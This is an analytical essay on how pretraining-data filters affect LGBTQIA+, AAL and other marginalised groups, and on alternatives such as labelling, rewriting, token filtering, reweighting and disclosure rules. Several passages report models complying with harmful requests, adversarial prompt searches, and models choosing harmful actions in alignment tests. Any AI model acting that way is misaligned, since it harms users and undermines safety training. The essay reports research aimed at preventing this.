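Some people object to more representation because they never agreed to be in the data. In QueerAF's *AI systems are censoring queer content and reducing LGBTQIA+ visibility* (2026), the writer fears both that filters will hide queer history and that AI companies have taken people's work without permission. A better toxicity filter addresses only the first fear. If it keeps a harmless post from a small support forum, the corpus becomes more representative, but the post's author may have intended it for a few dozen readers. Chatbot users face a similar problem. GLAAD cites a Stanford study that found six leading AI companies train on users' conversations by default.

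The risks are greater for people whose identity could put them in danger. In LGBT Tech's survey, 55% feared being outed. GLAAD's chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, warns in Axios' *GLAAD's CEO says AI bias puts LGBTQ+ people at risk* (2026) that a chatbot can infer who someone is from their questions. She adds that about 60 countries still criminalise being LGBTQ, and she wants users to be able to opt out of sharing their information. A model that understands queer slang better could give these users better answers, but it might also identify them more easily.

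Privacy also makes unfair filtering harder to detect. Measuring how much text by gay writers a filter removes requires knowing which writers are gay, but GLAAD wants companies not to infer or store this information unless people have opted in. Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* describes the general problem as building fairness while maintaining privacy. Researchers could instead test filters on writing from volunteers who have stated their identity and agreed to this use. The removal rates they find might not apply to people who keep their identity private, because those people might write differently.

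Consent does not settle who decides what good representation is. The anthropologist Mary L. Gray argues in QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026) that bias is more than a technical problem, because somebody has to define the categories and decide which mistakes are acceptable. A company could keep every harmless page about a group in its training data and still give the group's members no say in these decisions.

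### The objection from viewpoint neutrality

Conservative critics object that frameworks like GLAAD's are not neutral. An article by Segrest for the Daily Caller News Foundation makes this complaint in its title, *Promoters of homosexuality insist AI censor ‘homophobia’ but allow ‘gay’ expression* (2026). On this view, advocates ask developers to remove one side's speech and protect the other's.

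The objection has some force, because people disagree about what counts as hostile. Some consider a religious argument against same-sex marriage hateful, while others consider it an ordinary moral belief. A classifier trained on either group's labels would filter the corpus according to that group's judgement. Ellis's introduction to the GLAAD framework also states that "neutrality is no longer an option", which critics can fairly take as a rejection of their standard.

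GLAAD replies that following medical consensus and human rights standards is a matter of accuracy and safety, not political bias. This is a strong answer on conversion therapy, because whether it works is a factual question and major US medical organisations have condemned the practice. It is less decisive on questions that facts alone can't settle. When QueerAF asked Claude how much risk trans women pose to other women in public toilets, Claude described the physical risk as "statistically negligible", then added that access remains highly contested and set out the positions of campaigners on both sides. QueerAF criticised it for repeating anti-trans arguments after giving evidence against them. Someone who thinks the policy question also involves privacy could consider the answer fair.

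Threats and slurs can come from people on any side, so removing them is easier to defend as neutral than removing opinions. Protecting harmless speech can also benefit more than one side. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) reports that the problems GLAAD lists, including the suppression of legitimate speech, extend to "groups in political disfavor", which change with the government.

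Researchers could test part of the disagreement by collecting equally polite texts for and against a disputed position, matching them for length and style, and comparing how often a filter removes each kind. Studies of filters have mostly compared identities, dialects and places, so they provide little evidence on whether filters treat opposing views equally.

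## Alternatives to deleting documents

Deleting a document removes everything in it, so a filter can discard a memoir for one slur just as it discards a page of abuse. Better labels for toxicity classifiers prevent only some of these mistakes. Developers have also tried judging documents by the views they express, labelling or rewriting harmful passages, removing single words, and giving extra weight to the data that passes a filter. The papers on the text methods don't break down their main results by dialect or social group. OpenAI measured the effect on one group, women, when it built the image generator DALL·E 2.

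### Scoring the views in a document

A blocklist reacts to a word however the writer uses it. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to detect hostile views instead. They wrote short statements of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, which they called trigger phrases. They then attached each phrase to the opening of a document and used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to calculate how likely it was to come next:

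score(d) = max log P(t | d), over all trigger phrases t

A racist statement is a likely continuation of a white supremacist article, so the article scores high. The same statement is a less likely continuation of a history of segregation, even if the history contains many of the same words.

Eleven employees of the team's company, Cohere, checked how well this worked by labelling a sample of documents.

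| Proposed action | Harmful | Discusses or opposes harmful views | Harmless | Unreadable or not English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 9.43% | 5.86% | 83.16% | 1.55% |
| Keep | 0.66% | 0.80% | 92.66% | 5.88% |

Documents marked for removal were 14 times as likely to be harmful as the others, but more than four in five of the marked documents were harmless. The marked documents were also seven times as likely to discuss or oppose harmful views, so the method still confuses some anti-racist pages with racist ones. The marked sample seems to come from the highest-scoring 10% of documents, whereas the final filter removed only 3.7% of the data, so its error rate may have been lower.

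Models trained on the filtered data produced less toxic text than models trained on unfiltered data or on data filtered with a blocklist alone. They also predicted standard test passages better than the blocklist-only models, though slightly worse than the unfiltered ones. However, the team had first used a blocklist to remove documents containing slurs or explicit words. They had taken identity words such as "asian" off the list, but it would still have removed documents that used reclaimed slurs harmlessly.

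The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to process every document with every phrase, and smaller models did not reliably find the right documents. It also worked better with phrases about politics than with phrases about sexism or homophobia, so it may protect women and gay people less well. Ngo and colleagues did not report removal rates by group. They warn that someone could use the same method to remove opponents' speech. But a developer can publish a few trigger phrases, and critics can then see which views the filter was meant to remove.

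### Labelling toxic text

Another approach keeps the toxic text but marks it, so that a model can learn from it without imitating it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split documents into sentences and scored each with the toxicity classifier Detoxify. Before each sentence they placed a marker meaning "good" or "bad", depending on the score, and trained the model on the markers and sentences together. The model thus learned

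P(sentence | marker, preceding text)

To generate text, the researchers gave the model the "good" marker, and it continued with the kind of sentence that had followed this marker in training.

Labelling reduced the average toxicity score of the model's output by 92%, from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. Deleting the most toxic documents also reduced toxicity a great deal, but not as much as labelling. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, the labelled model did slightly better than the ordinary one, while the model trained on filtered data did worse. Labelling throughout pretraining also worked better than labelling only during the last half or last tenth.

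These models had only 124 million parameters, and Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the results, so another measure may show a smaller improvement. The method requires running a classifier over every sentence, which Korbak and colleagues consider little computation compared with pretraining. The main drawback is that the model can still produce abuse. When the researchers searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, the replies were still getting worse after ten rounds, although they remained far less toxic than the ordinary model's. Anyone who has the model's weights can also prompt it for toxic text by starting with the "bad" marker.

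Labelling documents probably affects marginalised groups differently from deleting them. Classifiers like Detoxify flag harmless sentences that are in AAL or contain identity words. If a developer deletes these sentences, the model can't learn from them. If the developer labels them "bad", the model still learns to read them but may avoid writing anything similar. That might be acceptable to AAL speakers who want a model to understand their dialect without replying in it. It would be worse for gay people if the model learned to avoid the word "gay". Researchers could check for both effects by measuring how well a model trained on labelled documents predicts AAL and how often it uses identity words after the "good" marker, but Korbak and colleagues measured neither.

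*Safety Pretraining* applied a similar idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages, with markers making up 5% of the text. During generation, a program compared several continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to a warning marker. As in Li and colleagues' experiment with text from 4chan, training on bad text made the model easier to steer away from producing it.

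### Rewriting harmful text with context

The same project also rewrote harmful pages. Classifiers rated FineWeb-Edu pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rewrote those rated 1 to 3 as lectures, podcasts and other educational formats. The researchers instructed it to keep the facts and explain why the subject was sensitive. This produced about 100 billion tokens. The researchers turned pages rated 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned these conversations into moral lessons.

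In one example, the original page is the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynching of Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, followed by leftover text from a comment form. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it was connected to racism. This adds moral context that the caption lacked, but the published part of the conversation no longer mentions Duluth, the year, or that such postcards were popular souvenirs.

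The researchers trained each model further on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and then measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning markers as well | About 8% |

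Keeping only the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise them. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that toxicity filtering makes models worse at detecting toxicity. Rewriting alone accounted for a modest part of the improvement. With warning markers added only after pretraining, about 30% of the harmful requests succeeded.

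This evidence covers harmful requests in general, including fraud and hacking, so it provides little information about how the models treat any particular group. The researchers also tried 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no clear increase in refusals, but they did not report the results by subject. A model could therefore refuse more questions about gay men's health, for example, without changing the overall refusal rate much.

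Rewriting also takes a lot of computing. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two calculations per parameter for each token it generates and six for each token it trains on. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would take as much computing as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 157 billion tokens. However, a developer only has to rewrite the text once and can reuse it for later models.

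When a model rewrites flagged documents, the larger harm to marginalised groups may be the loss of their own words. If a classifier wrongly flags a post in African American Language, a model instructed to write educational prose will probably turn it into standard English. The facts may survive, but the training data would then contain a text about the group in place of one written by a member. A count of documents mentioning Black Americans would not detect this loss.

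### Removing single tokens

Rewriting replaces a whole page because of a few bad passages. It is also possible to remove only the words that matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to judge every token in its context and tried two ways of dealing with the flagged ones. In one version they replaced each flagged token with a blank. In the other, the model could still read the token but received no training on predicting it:

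L = −Σ m_i log P(token i | the tokens before it)

Here m_i is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others, so flagged tokens contribute nothing to the loss L that training reduces.

Filtering out individual tokens could keep much more text than deleting whole documents. The documents that C4's blocklist removed averaged about 1,400 tokens. If three tokens had triggered the removal of a document that long, a token filter would have kept the other 1,397 or so.

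Rathi and Radford used token filtering to remove medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to preserve biology. They did not test it on offensive text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as poor at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about a thirtieth. In tests on a smaller model, token filtering also did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge.

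Toxicity is harder to remove in this way. The word "catheter" is almost always medical, but a hateful sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words. Rathi and Radford similarly note that a model will also have seen the words used in toxic text in harmless contexts. They found that even a few wrong labels made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more tokens, but this damages the model's performance on everything else. People often disagree about what is toxic, so the labels would probably contain more errors than those for medicine.

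The authors trained a classifier with 224 million parameters and report that running it takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. They did not measure the effect on any social group. For reclaimed slurs, it could matter whether the filter blanks out the word or lets the model read it without learning to produce it. Blanking it out would save the rest of a post but hide how group members use the word. Letting the model read it might preserve more of the model's understanding of that use, but this would have to be tested.

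### Narrow filters for dangerous knowledge

Developers can also reduce the loss by targeting more specific content. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the AI company Anthropic of a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one with the filter and one without.

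On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the filter lowered the model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, ordinary science, code and prose did not fall significantly.

In preliminary tests, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate classifier on documents that language models had written for the test, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. When Chen and colleagues used it to double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the filter no longer reduced dangerous knowledge at all. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones. A toxicity filter chosen by its score on artificial sentences could fail on real documents for the same reason.

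A weapons filter should remove little writing by or about marginalised groups, but the team did not publish removal rates that would confirm this. The filter could, for example, remove pages on the 1988 gas attack on Kurds in Halabja. It also does nothing about hate speech. The closest equivalent for hate speech would be to remove pages that promote hatred and keep those that discuss it, a distinction Mendu and colleagues drew when they labelled web pages.

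### OpenAI's correction for missing women

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI kept a broad filter and tried to repair its side effects. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered hundreds of millions of captioned images in 2022. The company trained one classifier to detect graphic violence and another to detect sexual content, starting from a few hundred examples of each, then had people label the images that were hard to classify. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images, accepting many false positives, because it is easier to train a model on something later than to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those removed did not break OpenAI's rules.

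To test the filters, the company trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one with the filters and one without. The filtered model produced less explicit material, but when prompted for "a ceo", it showed almost only men. The unfiltered model also showed more men than women, but the imbalance was less extreme.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by about 9% (0.86/0.94 ≈ 0.91). OpenAI suggests that the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often and that the classifiers may have been biased. The change in the captions looks too small to explain the near-disappearance of female chief executives. The filters may have removed more women from business pictures than from others, or the model may have exaggerated the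 imbalance in its data.

The company did not put the deleted images back. Instead, it gave some of the remaining ones more influence on training. It trained a simple classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to estimate the probability p that an image came from the unfiltered one. Each remaining image then received the weight

w = p / (1 − p)

If p is 0.8, images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. During training, the error on that image counts four times, much as if the dataset contained four copies of it.

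OpenAI illustrates the problem with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves twice as many cats as dogs. The formula gives these weights:

| | Share before | Share after | p | Weight | Share after × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/7 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| Dogs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

A dog counts twice as much as a cat, which restores the original balance.

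The classifier must not be too accurate. If it learned exactly which images the filters remove, it would give every remaining image the same weight, and the reweighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple model built on a small version of CLIP, which could recognise broad kinds of image without predicting the filters' decision on each one.

With the weights applied, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1% more frequent. OpenAI lists the two words in the opposite order, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reads the figures this way, and this reading fits the earlier drops of 14% and 6%. On this reading, "woman" lost about 2% relative to "man" instead of 8.5%, so the weights corrected roughly three quarters of the shift. The retrained model's images also came closer to the unfiltered model's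 on the examples OpenAI had found.

This is good evidence that reweighting can undo much of a filter's effect on a large group. It also takes little compute, since counting the words took only minutes. But the aim was only to restore the original balance, including any bias it already had. Reweighting cannot bring back a kind of picture that the filters removed completely, such as a culture's only images of ceremonial nudity. OpenAI reports improvement for most of the words it checked, but gives figures only for "woman" and "man".

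Reweighting is also harder for small groups. C4's blocklist kept 58% of documents labelled AAL and 92.4% of all documents, so each surviving AAL document would need about 1.6 times the weight of an average one. FineWeb-Edu kept such documents about a thirtieth as often as others, so they would need about 30 times the weight. Counting a few documents that heavily could make a model memorise them. OpenAI found that every training image that DALL·E 2's predecessors copied had many near-duplicates in the data. If the dialect detector mislabels lists of rappers' names as AAL, those lists would also get the extra weight.

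OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for the next version, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. It did so partly because the broad filters had removed too many images of women. The card gives no removal rates for the old and new filters. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked white, young and female. OpenAI had also changed much else, so this does not show what effect the filter changes had.

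### Adding data

Reweighting can only change the influence of documents a developer already has. If the crawl collected little of a community's writing, the developer has to find more.

An experiment on a different subject suggests that adding text can do more than removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether stories and articles about badly behaved AI systems make language models behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios in which they had to choose between a responsible action and a harmful one. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing documents about AI, which made up over 9% of the pretraining data, reduced this to 31%. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%.

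The team had written these documents to match the test scenarios, which could explain much of the effect, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which they had written none. Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only in the last tenth of training, so a developer might not have to retrain a model from scratch. Adding the documents lowered average scores on general benchmarks by at most four percentage points.

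The study concerned how models act as AI assistants, so it doesn't show that favourable or accurate text about a marginalised group would improve how models treat that group. Artificial text also wouldn't supply the group's own writing. Quantity is another problem, because one percent of the training data in this experiment was about 5.5 billion tokens, whereas the documents labelled AAL in C4 contain roughly 120 million tokens if they are of average length. Many of those labels are also wrong.

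Developers can also ask people who know a language to choose the sources of training text. The best-known attempt is ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus that the volunteer research project BigScience assembled in 2022 to train the language model BLOOM. It covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants proposed and documented the sources for more than half of the text. The rest came from a filtered web crawl, and fluent speakers helped to choose the filter settings for their languages. This approach lets people who can read the text decide what counts as good. But it takes a great deal of work, and people who volunteer for a research project may not represent everyone who speaks their language. BLOOM also differs from other models in size, languages and training, so comparing it with them can't isolate the effect of how its sources were chosen.

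Some communities go further and keep control of their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It licenses its data under a principle of guardianship, which requires that uses benefit Māori people. Such arrangements address the lack of consent, which a fairer filter cannot do. They also make it harder to include the data in an open corpus that anyone may copy. A community may decide to keep its data out of general-purpose models entirely, in which case those models will continue to work less well in the community's language.

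If a developer obtains such data, when a model trains on it may matter. Pouget and colleagues' image models kept some of their worldwide knowledge when trained on global data first and English captions last, whereas the benefit in Tice and colleagues' experiment came mostly from data added near the end of training. Neither experiment used community-governed data, so the best point in training to introduce it is unknown.

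### Disclosure

A developer who still deletes documents can at least report what the filters remove. The most useful figures would be the removal rate for each group and for the whole corpus at every filtering step, and the share of removed documents that readers consider harmless.

A small random sample isn't enough to estimate how often a filter removes documents in a rare dialect. If 0.07% of documents are in the dialect, a sample of 100,000 contains about 70 of them, and an estimated removal rate of 40% would have a margin of error of more than 11 percentage points. With 1,000 documents known to be in the dialect, the margin falls to about three points. Volunteers could supply these documents, and the calculation takes little compute compared with training.

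Existing documentation only partly covers what filters remove. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, contain standard questions about how people collected and cleaned a dataset, which groups it identifies, and whether the raw data still exists. If it does, others can calculate removal rates. The report card proposed in *Safety Pretraining* describes how much harmful text a corpus contains but not what harmless text its developers removed.

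The European Union's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including an open model, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

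The form requires companies to describe, only in general terms, the measures they took to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material. It gives keyword lists and classifiers as examples of these measures. Companies don't have to reveal trade secrets. This section of the form expressly excludes "data selection practices", such as those meant to make a model more capable, so it does not cover quality filters. It also seems not to cover filters for content that is offensive but legal.

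Other sections provide some clues. A company that used only part of a large public dataset, such as a Common Crawl snapshot, must say in general terms how it chose that part, and might mention a quality filter. If it scraped the web itself, it must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them, though smaller firms can list fewer. Small community sites will rarely appear on the list, because they contribute little text. Companies must also describe the languages in their data, but they have to describe national, regional or demographic characteristics only where the information is relevant, practicable to give and readily available.

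The Commission says that the summaries may help others assess how diverse the data is and protect people from discrimination. But the form records the size of the training data only after processing, and only as one of three broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. Without the size before filtering, readers can't calculate the overall removal rate, let alone the rate for a particular group.

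The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that a recent amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but left this date unchanged. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. The office can penalise a company for an incomplete summary, but the form gives it no basis for demanding removal rates by group. Companies may add such figures voluntarily in the form's spaces for further comments.
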